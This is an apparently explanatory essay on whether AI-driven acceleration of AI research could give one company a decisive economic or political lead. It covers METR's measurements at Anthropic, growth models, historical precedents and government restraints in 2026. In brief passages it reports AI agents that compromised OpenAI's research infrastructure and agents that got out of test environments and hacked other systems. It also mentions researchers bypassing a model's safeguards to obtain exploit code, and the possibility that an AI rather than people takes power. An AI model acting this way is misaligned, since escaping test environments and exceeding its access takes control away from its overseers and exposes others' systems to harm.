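Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Todd extrapolated from these figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation is fragile because the 26% is based on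 ratings by Claude models, and the work that Claude doesn't yet lead may be the hardest to hand over.

Deciding what to try next is probably the most important part of that remaining work. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than the human researcher had. Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% the following April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

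An AI could be excellent at choosing the next experiment within a known problem and still fail to find the idea that makes the problem easy. An intelligence explosion would eventually require both skills, although choosing experiments well could by itself speed up a company's research a good deal.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

All of these measure research activity or skill, but a company can do twice as much research without making twice the progress. METR tried to measure the progress itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. Salvaggio writes that Anthropic commissioned the work, but METR says it took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models.

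The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thought this might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

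Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and the pseudonymous invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, warns that this gave it a reason to make its progress look fast. Yet in August the company had understated the speed-up from AI, publicly putting it at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the same document.

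The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that the company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Outsiders depend heavily on the company itself for information, which is worrying for anyone watching for a runaway leader. Before METR's report, they had mainly Anthropic's own statements, such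 as the estimate of at least 1.5 times that Mowshowitz cites from the document published with Claude Opus 5.5. METR could make its own estimate only because Anthropic gave it access.

### What could stop the loop

Compute is the limit that sceptics mention most. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that progress depends on compute and data as well as research work, and that AI directly increases only the research work. Researchers also find the easiest ideas first. If, for illustration, the speed of progress rose with the square root of research work when compute is fixed, doubling it would take four times the work, and a tenfold speed-up would take a hundred times.

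Linch uses this reasoning to argue that AI must already be helping with research far more than METR's figure of two suggests. That is right, but it also means that each further gain is harder than the last, so there is reason to doubt that a company will get from two to ten soon. AI that does research also needs compute, and the chips that run it are not available for experiments. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users at OpenAI run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents.

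Tasks that AI still fails at set another limit. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their normal speed, measured by the time it takes today, research can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. If the share is a quarter, the limit is four times as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottleneck.

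Training a model takes time, whether people or AI design it. Accidents can also cause delays. In July OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security. A company that is only weeks ahead could lose its lead because of one such incident, and it may have to stop and check more often as it relies more on AI to do its research.

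Believers have an answer to each of these. Choosing better experiments gets more out of the same compute, and Claude's rising score at picking the next step suggests that AI is improving at that. Success rates are rising even on the tasks where agents do badly. Developers can also update a model, or improve the software around it, without training a new one from scratch. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Without it, outsiders can't check how thoroughly METR looked for them.

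If the answers are right, we can only extrapolate what happens next. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study, cites economic models in which automation compresses many years of progress into months. Cotra reckons that if the acceleration compounds, a projection she herself calls naive gives superintelligence within a year. The recent record is a reason to avoid confidence in either direction. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

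But a fast loop would not necessarily produce a lone leader. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, in which only compute limits the pace. If several companies reached that stage, each would progress roughly in proportion to its compute. OpenAI used about one and a half times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Even if that made its progress one and a half times as fast, the ground it gained in a year would be what Anthropic covers in about six months. That is a useful advantage, but far less than five years. The loop turns a short lead into a huge one mainly while only one company has it.

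Some of what speeds up the leader also reaches its rivals. Invertedpassion describes an industry, already worth about $10 billion, that builds simulated workplaces where AI models practise. The leading laboratories buy thousands of these. Suppliers can sell the same improvement to everyone, so it can speed up the whole field without widening anyone's lead.

### What a widening lead would look like

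Most figures that companies publish can't show whether a lead is growing, because they describe only one company. Anthropic gains nothing on OpenAI by doubling its speed if OpenAI doubles its own. Something like that may have happened in 2026, when Anthropic's progress roughly doubled but first place in the main public ranking changed hands at least five times and the top companies stayed within a few points of one another. This is evidence against a widening lead, though it covers only models that outsiders could test. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration at Anthropic is much harder to see without its unreleased models.

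A better test would have the same evaluator examine the best internal model at each leading company on the same day, using private tasks, and repeat this every six months. METR has worked inside Anthropic but would need equal access to its rivals to do this. The results would show how many months a rival is behind the leader and the ratio between the lengths of the tasks their models can handle.

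Both numbers are necessary because the lag can stay at six months while the gap in ability grows enormously, as in the example of the tenfold speed-up. At the pace that Kinniment and colleagues measured, a six-month lag means a ratio of about three. With the same lag, a ratio of ten would mean that the leader had been moving at twice that pace, and a ratio of 100 would mean four times that pace. The clearest sign that one company was leaving the others behind would be growth in the lag itself, say from six months to a year over two or three rounds of testing, because rivals would then be taking longer to reach levels the leader had already passed.

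## Would economic growth make the lead permanent?

A leader whose rivals are six months behind could use the time to grow rich. In an August 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson asked whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than all other countries combined, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He also considered, more briefly, whether a company could do the same.

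### How one economy could outgrow the others

In recent history, economies have grown at fairly steady rates. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays larger by the same proportion. Davidson expects growth to speed up once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. An economy could then use its output to build more AI and robots, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would rise as it got bigger.

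Suppose economy A starts at 150 and economy B at 100. With constant growth, both grow by 3% a year. With accelerating growth, each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so A starts at 3% a year and B at 2%. Their sizes then follow the formula that Davidson uses for his charts:

size after *t* years = starting size ÷ (1 − starting growth rate × *t*)

| Year | Constant growth: A | B | A's share | Accelerating growth: A | B | A's share |
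|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 100 | 60% | 150 | 100 | 60% |
| 10 | 202 | 134 | 60% | 214 | 125 | 63% |
| 20 | 271 | 181 | 60% | 375 | 167 | 69% |
| 30 | 364 | 243 | 60% | 1,500 | 250 | 86% |
| 33 | 398 | 265 | 60% | 15,000 | 294 | 98% |

The formula gives A an infinite output soon after year 33, so it can describe growth only until the economy reaches a physical limit. B follows the same path as A, about 17 years behind. That lag never grows, but A's output multiplies many times over during those 17 years.

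For two companies six months apart on the same path, the gap in size depends on how fast the leader's output doubles. The leader is 1.4 times as large as its rival if its output doubles every year, and 64 times as large if it doubles every month.

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), written for the US government, collects estimates that AI will raise output by about 1% to 45%, mostly over ten years. Even the highest adds less than four percentage points a year to growth. But all the estimates are for AI that replaces only part of human labour. For AI that could do every human task, the council cites a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, in which the economy grows by 45% a year. At that rate output doubles in under two years, which is about as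 fast as growth would have to be for Davidson's argument to work.

### Trade and copying

One of Davidson's objections to his own argument is that countries trade, so a country's growth depends on its partners' output as well as its own. If the United States has 25% of world output and refuses to trade, the countries producing the other 75% can trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow the world, a country therefore has to start with more than half of world output, or find allies who bring the total above half.

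He thinks the United States could come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If AI raised American output eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would go from 25% to about 72%. The same relative growth would leave a company far short of a majority. Alphabet's revenue was equal to about 0.3% of world output in 2024, and an eightfold rise would take it to about 2.4%. To match the rest of the world combined, Alphabet would have to grow more than 300-fold relative to everyone else.

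Even a country with more than half of world output would depend on others for essential goods, such as advanced chips, which no country can make alone. Davidson doesn't think this would matter much. If cutting off trade reduced everyone's output to a third, the leader would still have more than half of what remained, and if output were doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. The leader could also threaten to cut off trade to get better terms.

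He takes copying more seriously. A leader has to discover new technology, while followers can buy it, take it apart and learn from it, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for decades. AI might even encourage copying. An American AI company would have plenty of mental labour to sell but few of the world's factories, so it would earn most by working with foreign manufacturers. If its AI taught a German firm to build better robots, the robots would be in Germany, where the government could tax them. The US government could ban such deals, but American firms would then lose income and might lose customers to Chinese rivals.

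Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort.

The lead could still be temporary, because followers catch up once growth reaches the limits of technology. Davidson suggests that a leader could prevent this by claiming unowned resources, above all in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output might take 90% of the new resources and keep that share even after others matched its technology. He leaves open whether a country with 60% could take nearly everything.

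### Could a company do it alone?

Davidson calls this "strikingly plausible" but unlikely. A company can refuse sales that would help a rival more easily than a country can, because a country would have to stop thousands of independent firms from making them. In his scenario, the company first gets a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's compute. It then has to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital (factories, machines and buildings) before a rival catches up.

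Davidson puts the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion, so the company could not buy half of it. It would have to build machines that build more machines. If it started with $1 trillion of these machines and they doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Davidson estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI. At that speed, the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months, less than half a percent of what everyone else has.

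He later added a note that rates the company's chances higher. He now thinks the counting should start after AI has finished improving its own software, when the company's AI would be far more capable than the first AGI and might design factories that grow much faster.

Kokotajlo was more confident when the two discussed the essay online. He thought a company could sell lucrative products and spend the income on raw materials and labour to build robot factories. Once the factories could expand fast enough without outside help, the company would outgrow the rest of the world combined, and its cash would hardly matter any more.

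This plan is better than hoarding everything, the weak point of his 2019 argument, because the company has an income while it keeps its most important technology to itself. The plan needs the factories because sales alone could never bring in more than the company's customers earned, and so could not make it bigger than the rest of the world.

Davidson doubted that other companies would cooperate on such terms. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and nobody can yet replace them. It could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the leader's rival. Kokotajlo replied that a company with superintelligence could buy ASML, hack it, or hire away its staff and suppliers. Davidson thought hacking would fail, because firms like ASML keep their secrets on machines with no internet connection and in people's heads. He also thought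 going to the suppliers would take months, because ASML's factories contain many years of the suppliers' output. He conceded that ASML would lose its bargaining power if the leader could sabotage its rivals for years, because ASML would then have nobody else to wait for.

Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how quickly rivals could copy the leader's products. Kokotajlo argued that if one company's AI made progress 100 times as fast as people do, human engineers would still need months or years to take its products apart and understand them, and by then the products would be obsolete. Davidson had assumed that the copiers would have good AI too, so copying should speed up as much as inventing. When he worked through an intelligence explosion as fast as the one in AI 2027, he agreed that AI six months behind might be too weak to copy in time. But he expected the software gains to run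 out at some point. Followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's, and they could catch up if the robot economy still had years of growth ahead.

Kokotajlo and Davidson differ mainly about how soon factories could double in months instead of years. Kokotajlo put the chance that superintelligent AI could develop something like self-replicating nanotechnology in under three months at between 5% and 50%, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5%. Davidson ended up finding the company's plan more plausible than before, but still bet against it on economic grounds. In the scenario he thought most plausible, the company had a six-month lead and $250 billion of physical capital. To overtake $400 trillion in that time, its capital would have to double every 17 days on average.

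### RAND's model of a lasting lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, presents a mathematical model of the same question. It uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a situation in which a leader's advantage reinforces itself, so that the gap widens and the follower cannot close it in time. The term describes a capacity to dominate and leaves open whether the leader would use it.

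The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in three things:

- technology, meaning how good each side's AI is;
- deployment, meaning how widely each side uses AI in its economy;
- hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and power available to run it.

A version in which investment responds slowly also tracks the gap in ordinary capital. The gaps are natural logarithms of the ratio between the two sides, so zero means equality and about 4.6 means a hundredfold difference. They combine into an income gap:

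income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + deployment gap)

In the simplest case, with enough hardware and fast investment, the outcome depends on a race between two processes. Using AI widely produces experience and data that improve the technology, and better technology leads to wider use. Against this, the follower copies the technology and adopts it. If the technology gap does not feed on itself directly, the lead grows when

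learning × adoption > technology catch-up × deployment catch-up

Here, learning measures how strongly a deployment gap widens the technology gap each year, and adoption measures how strongly a technology gap widens the deployment gap. Suppose the follower would close each gap at 20% a year if nothing else happened, which makes the right-hand side 0.04. If learning and adoption are both 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the lead shrinks. If both are 0.3, it is 0.09 and the lead grows. So a leader can extend its lead even if rivals keep copying it and its AI doesn't speed up AI research.

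When hardware is scarce, a different loop can have the same effect. The leader spends its extra income on chips, which let it use more AI. It learns from that use, its AI improves, and its income rises again. The condition is now

learning × reinvestment > technology catch-up × (hardware catch-up − reinvestment)

where reinvestment is how strongly an income gap widens the hardware gap. In one of Sytsma's examples, learning is 0.9, reinvestment is 0.1 and both catch-up rates are 0.2, so the left-hand side is 0.09 and the right-hand side 0.02. A shortage of chips, which people might expect to hold the leader back, then protects it, because the leader can afford more of them.

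Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different inputs. In each run the leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which outside advantages widened its lead. The economies converged in about 20% of the runs. The table shows how many of the 4,000 runs reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. To open a gap that large, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

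| Head start | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how many runs converged. In the remaining runs, the model's conditions for a growing gap held, but the gap grew so slowly that few people would call it dominance. After 20 years, the leader's income averaged only 1.3 times the follower's.

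An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. The hardware loop accounted for 80 of the remaining runs, and the loop between use and learning for just two. In a shorter article with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 years without one. Rivals six months or two years behind would have plenty of time to respond, if they were still able to.

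Sytsma tested this by letting the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. The toughest response, which Sytsma calls full-stack denial, combines tight controls on advanced chips with restrictions on the supplies the leader needs to expand. At full strength, it averted a hundredfold gap in 11.5% of the cases with an intelligence explosion and 92.8% of those without one. Acting earlier raised the success rate in the explosion cases to about 25%. A milder response, limiting the leader's sales in other countries, averted the gap in 0.8% of the cases with an explosion and 19.3% of those without.

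The 92.8% comes from only about 80 runs, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The more useful result is that chip controls work well against a leader that depends on buying more chips, but much less well against one whose AI keeps improving itself.

### Why the percentages are not probabilities

Sytsma chose a wide range for each uncertain input and drew values evenly from it, to find out what could happen under many different assumptions. The table's figures of 39% to 62% are therefore not estimates of the chance that the first developer of AGI will become a hundred times richer than its rival. Sytsma presents the results as possible dynamics and warns against treating them as forecasts.

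The most important input is technology feedback, which ranges from −0.30 to 0.50. A negative value means that a technology gap tends to close by itself, and a positive value means that it tends to widen by itself, as in an intelligence explosion. Positive values make up five-eighths of the range, so drawing evenly from it builds an explosion into 62.5% of the runs before the model has calculated anything. With a range of −0.50 to 0.30, the share would have been 37.5%.

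The two ends of the range also have very different support. The negative end comes from research on how quickly knowledge loses its value. Sytsma based the positive end on an estimate that automation would make software progress four times as fast, then assumed that half of this progress matters for overall technology and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. These guesses are reasonable for exploring a model, but they are not evidence of how likely an explosion is.

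Every run with a positive value counts as diverging, so at most 37.5% of the runs could have converged. About 20% did, which is more than half of those that could. The headline makes convergence look much rarer than it is among the runs without an explosion.

About 2,500 runs should have contained an intelligence explosion, and 1,942 of them (78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 (about 5%) did. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 10% chance would therefore put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13%, compared with 51% across all the runs. Even 13% is only an illustration, because the other inputs were also sampled evenly from ranges. For example, the strengths of learning and adoption run from 0 to 1, with no historical evidence for which values are likely.

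Other assumptions favour the leader. The model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so the leader never runs short of people for work that machines do badly. Sytsma finds that a decisive advantage can still appear without this assumption, though the timing might change. The model also keeps catch-up rates the same however large the gap gets. If followers copied faster when they had more to copy, some gaps that grow without end in the model would level off, though possibly at a very large size.

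The model compares economies rather than companies, which is a bigger problem for a forecast about Google or OpenAI. Sytsma's leader can put as much as 10% of its national income into AI hardware every year, and it has its own workforce, land and industry. A company has to buy or rent these, often from people who would lose if it took over. The model also leaves out alliances, so the follower can't join forces with anyone. And since it has only two sides, a win for the leader could mean one dominant American company or an American economy with five strong ones.

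### Why earlier leads eroded

Britain tried for more than a century to keep its industrial technology at home. Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts ten major laws passed between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. From 1749 it was a crime to entice any manufacturing worker abroad. Parliament repealed many of the restrictions in 1824 and 1825, and the last controls on exporting machines in 1843.

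The laws didn't work for long. Samuel Slater left Derbyshire for America after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded a builder of textile machines. Francis Cabot Lowell, an American visitor, obtained the design of the power loom in 1810–11. French manufacturers sent agents to offer workers in British workshops high wages, and sometimes sent recruits back to fetch newer machines and more colleagues. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, found from government records that the bans became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite the officials' ingenuity.

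Many British industrialists opposed the policy too, because it limited their market and encouraged other countries to develop their own machinery, according to *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* on Grace's Guide. An AI company that stopped selling its best models would face both problems.

Skilled people mattered more than the machines. In 1783 someone shipped a spinning mule, then the latest kind of spinning machine, to Philadelphia, but a mechanic there who had already built a simpler machine failed to assemble it. AI could make copying harder or easier. If AIs did all of a company's research, a rival could not hire away someone like Slater, because no employee would know enough. But someone who stole a model could ask it how it worked, and so would not need to recruit an expert.

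In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) considered the British case and argued that a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI project does, and that a project would have to keep its secrets for only a few years, whereas Britain had to keep them for decades. This distinction is fair while the project stays in the laboratory. But a company trying to outgrow the rest of the world has to build factories, hire contractors and sell products in many countries, so it starts to leak like an economy.

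He later admitted, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company has secrets that would take its rivals three years to rediscover. If everyone starts to innovate ten times as fast, the same secrets give it a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the company would need ten times as many secrets.

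Whether a leading project can keep its lead depends on where its new ideas come from. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the leader's lead in time stays the same. But if the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from public sources, its rivals get them too. Kokotajlo compared this to a strong wind that pushes two cars along equally, so that the front car gets a little further ahead in distance but its lead in time shrinks sharply. He concluded that a lead is hard to keep when progress is spread over many projects. He also reported that Paul Christiano thought a decisive lead was plausible for a major nation but not for a company.

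The Council of Economic Advisers uses the Great Divergence as its model for AI. This was the lasting gap that opened after the Industrial Revolution, when countries that industrialised grew much faster than those that did not. Many poorer countries began to grow faster than the richest ones only in the last 25 years. The council wants America to dominate AI, so the comparison suits its purpose, but the divergence was real. However, it separated a group of countries from the rest, and Britain didn't keep its lead within that group. The closest parallel for AI would be several companies or countries getting rich together while others fell behind.

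For one company to do what Britain could not, it would have to make most of the important discoveries itself. Kokotajlo guessed in his review that 30% of the strategically relevant research might be enough, if the company had that share at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Nobody publishes companies' shares of this research, but their shares of compute give a rough idea. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI had about 28% of the compute used by the five largest developers, and Google DeepMind about 26%. By this measure, two companies were close to the 30% threshold at the same time, and each would have made it harder for the other to dominate.

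## Could a company rule over governments, and who would hold the power?

Even a company that made most of the important discoveries would have to keep its computers in some country, and that country's government could tax, search or seize the company. To rule the world, the company would have to overcome its own government and then all the others. Even if its technology proved strong enough, the AI might take power instead, or the government might take over the company and use the AI.

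### What the company would still lack

A state has territory, armed forces and laws that most people obey. No AI company had any of these in 2026. An AI company's data centres stand on land that a state governs, and the state can arrest the company's executives and freeze its bank accounts.

An AI company also depends on other businesses. TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including those Google designs for itself. The biggest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so they are hard to hide and easy to cut off from power.

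In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading company's executives make almost every important decision, and only the US government could stop them. A critic argued in 2025 that such a company would depend on other firms, so AGI would come from an ecosystem of firms and not from a single one. The critic thought investors, suppliers and customers would also have a say.

The company in the scenario never makes a profit because it spends its growing income on compute. It has to keep raising money, and each new investor or lender gets a chance to examine the company and set conditions. Building its own data centres wouldn't make it independent. OpenAI's plan to do this, Stargate, makes it less dependent on Microsoft but more dependent on SoftBank for capital, Oracle for servers and TSMC for chips.

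The critic also doubted that the income would grow so fast. In the revenue forecast behind *AI 2027*, the company charges $2,000 a month for an AI office worker, $10,000 for a programmer and $20,000 for a researcher. With rivals less than a year behind, competition would probably push those prices down. To earn more, the company would need many other firms to adapt its AI to particular workplaces. Those firms would keep part of the profit, and serving them would use compute the company wanted for its own research.

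This describes the AI companies of 2026 well, but outside partners don't always restrain a company's leaders. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within a week with Microsoft's support. The critic rightly took this as evidence of how much a big partner matters, but Microsoft sided with Altman against the board that was supposed to oversee him.

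The argument also applies less to Google than to OpenAI, since Google designs its own chips and can fund its AI from advertising profits. The critic conceded that these limits would increasingly break down once superintelligence existed. A company whose AI could earn money, design chips and run factories would need its partners much less. Until then, a government can pressure the company directly or through its partners.

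### How far governments restrained AI companies in 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using them, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but obeyed it. Because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone.

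The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of compute. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. If that is right, the government shut off a product with hundreds of millions of users over something older models could already do.

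On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had by then agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for its current and future models. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to bring the controls back. Anthropic also promised officials early access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and some of its compute.

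Anthropic resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It withdrew Fable only after a legal order. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Bove points out that Anthropic relied on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which a hostile government could have made very difficult. OpenAI was more accommodating and limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, though Altman complained about the process.

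The June order is good evidence that a government can restrain a company that needs customers and a stock-market listing, but weaker evidence that it can restrain one trying to take power. The order didn't stop Anthropic's American employees from using the models or the company from training new ones, which is the work a company seeking power would care about most.

A harder case arose in the autumn, because the public knew nothing about the research involved. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether they all did. The New York Times attributed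 the request to the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency. According to a summary of its account in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted any further research to stay within a small team that worked closely with it.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI responded in a joint statement on 5 December that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their best models. They announced no pause and cited a prominent cryptographer's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Three days later the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Outsiders therefore can't tell exactly what the government asked for or whether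 the companies complied.

Government control may also be tighter than it looks. VandeHei reports, without naming a source, that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. But the government learned of the weaknesses in encryption because the companies reported them. A company that planned to defy the government would not report such a discovery, and officials can't restrain research they don't know about.

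The European Union has more open powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. 3% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue is about $10.5 billion. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

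These powers matter to a company that wants European customers, but the Commission cannot close a data centre in Texas. One government's control over a company can also give it power over other governments. The American order in June cut off Europeans along with everyone else, and Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the ability to do this a "kill switch".

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports results from the ninth wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The experts gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Respondents who expected a restriction early pointed to the EU's new powers and to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview, which they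 took as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough to restrict. Those who expected it late thought that companies would hold back voluntarily and that governments usually regulate the use of a product rather than its release.

The survey closed on 10 June, two days before the order to Anthropic. That order doesn't count as the kind of restriction the question describes, because Anthropic had already released the models. But if VandeHei is right about the rejected models, such a restriction may already have happened unannounced. After the events of 2026, 50% looks low as the probability that a major government will be willing to step in. But nobody has tested whether a government could enforce its decision on a company that refused.

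### Would the best AI win a war?

If courts and regulators fail to restrain the company, a government can use force. The company would then need its own military power or some other way to make force useless against it.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case that AGI would bring military dominance, then argues against it. The argument for dominance is that AGI could automate most or all labour. Large groups of AGI systems working together could then speed up economic growth and technological progress, and help whoever controls them make better decisions. A country far enough ahead in wealth and technology would also get ahead in weapons. An intelligence explosion could make all of this happen quickly.

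They doubt this partly because AI may improve in many steps, none of them decisive. An AI at level 30 might defeat an opponent whose AI is at level 15 but not one whose AI is at level 29. Armed forces also need large numbers of weapons, and robots that could build them quickly have improved more slowly than software. A country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons is also very hard to conquer, so the leader in AI would need some way to undermine that threat.

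Rivals would also act before they were overtaken. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale for computer security, whose top level means a company can hold off the best-resourced state attackers. AI companies are thought to be at level 2 or 3, so a foreign government could probably steal their models. A country that believed it was about to fall under a rival's control might sabotage the rival's data centres or attack them with missiles.

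They accept that an intelligence explosion could give a developer a big enough lead, but they argue that the developer might lose control of AI that improved so fast. In that case, no person or company would have a decisive strategic advantage, though the AI might. This argument counts strongly against rule by people but not against rule by an AI.

None of these points is conclusive, as the paper says. AI might help companies protect their models, and governments might not dare to attack a nuclear power's data centres. But the arguments are mostly about countries, and a company would start from a much weaker position, with no army, weapons factories or nuclear deterrent, under a government that may have all three. If it built weapons in large numbers, its government would very likely notice.

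Governments will act on what they believe about dominance, correct or not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with a simple game between two countries. In the version that supports racing, a country scores 4 points if it alone races to AGI, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does. Racing then scores higher whatever the rival does. The paper lowers the 4 to 3 because dominance is doubtful, and the 2 to 1 because a race raises the risk of catastrophe. Even then, racing scores the same as holding back if the rival holds back, and one point more if the rival races. The case against racing therefore depends on the paper's further claim that a country can make its rival less likely to race by holding back itself and by using deterrence and cooperation.

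In their RAND essay *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to survive a period in which someone else has better AI, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The country would make its own AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. They take the idea from the Cold War, when similar developments helped to stabilise the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers.

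If this works, a government without the best AI can stay independent by holding out until it catches up, which would have taken six to nine months given the gaps in 2026. The strategy is less useful if the lead keeps growing, because the government would never catch up. It also assumes that the danger comes from another country. A government facing one of its own companies could use the same defences, but it might rely on that company's technology to run them unless it had built up its own AI or could use another company's.

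### A company that did govern

A company has ruled a large part of the world before. Queen Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. For about 150 years it was mainly a trading business, with fortified posts on the Indian coast and soldiers to guard them.

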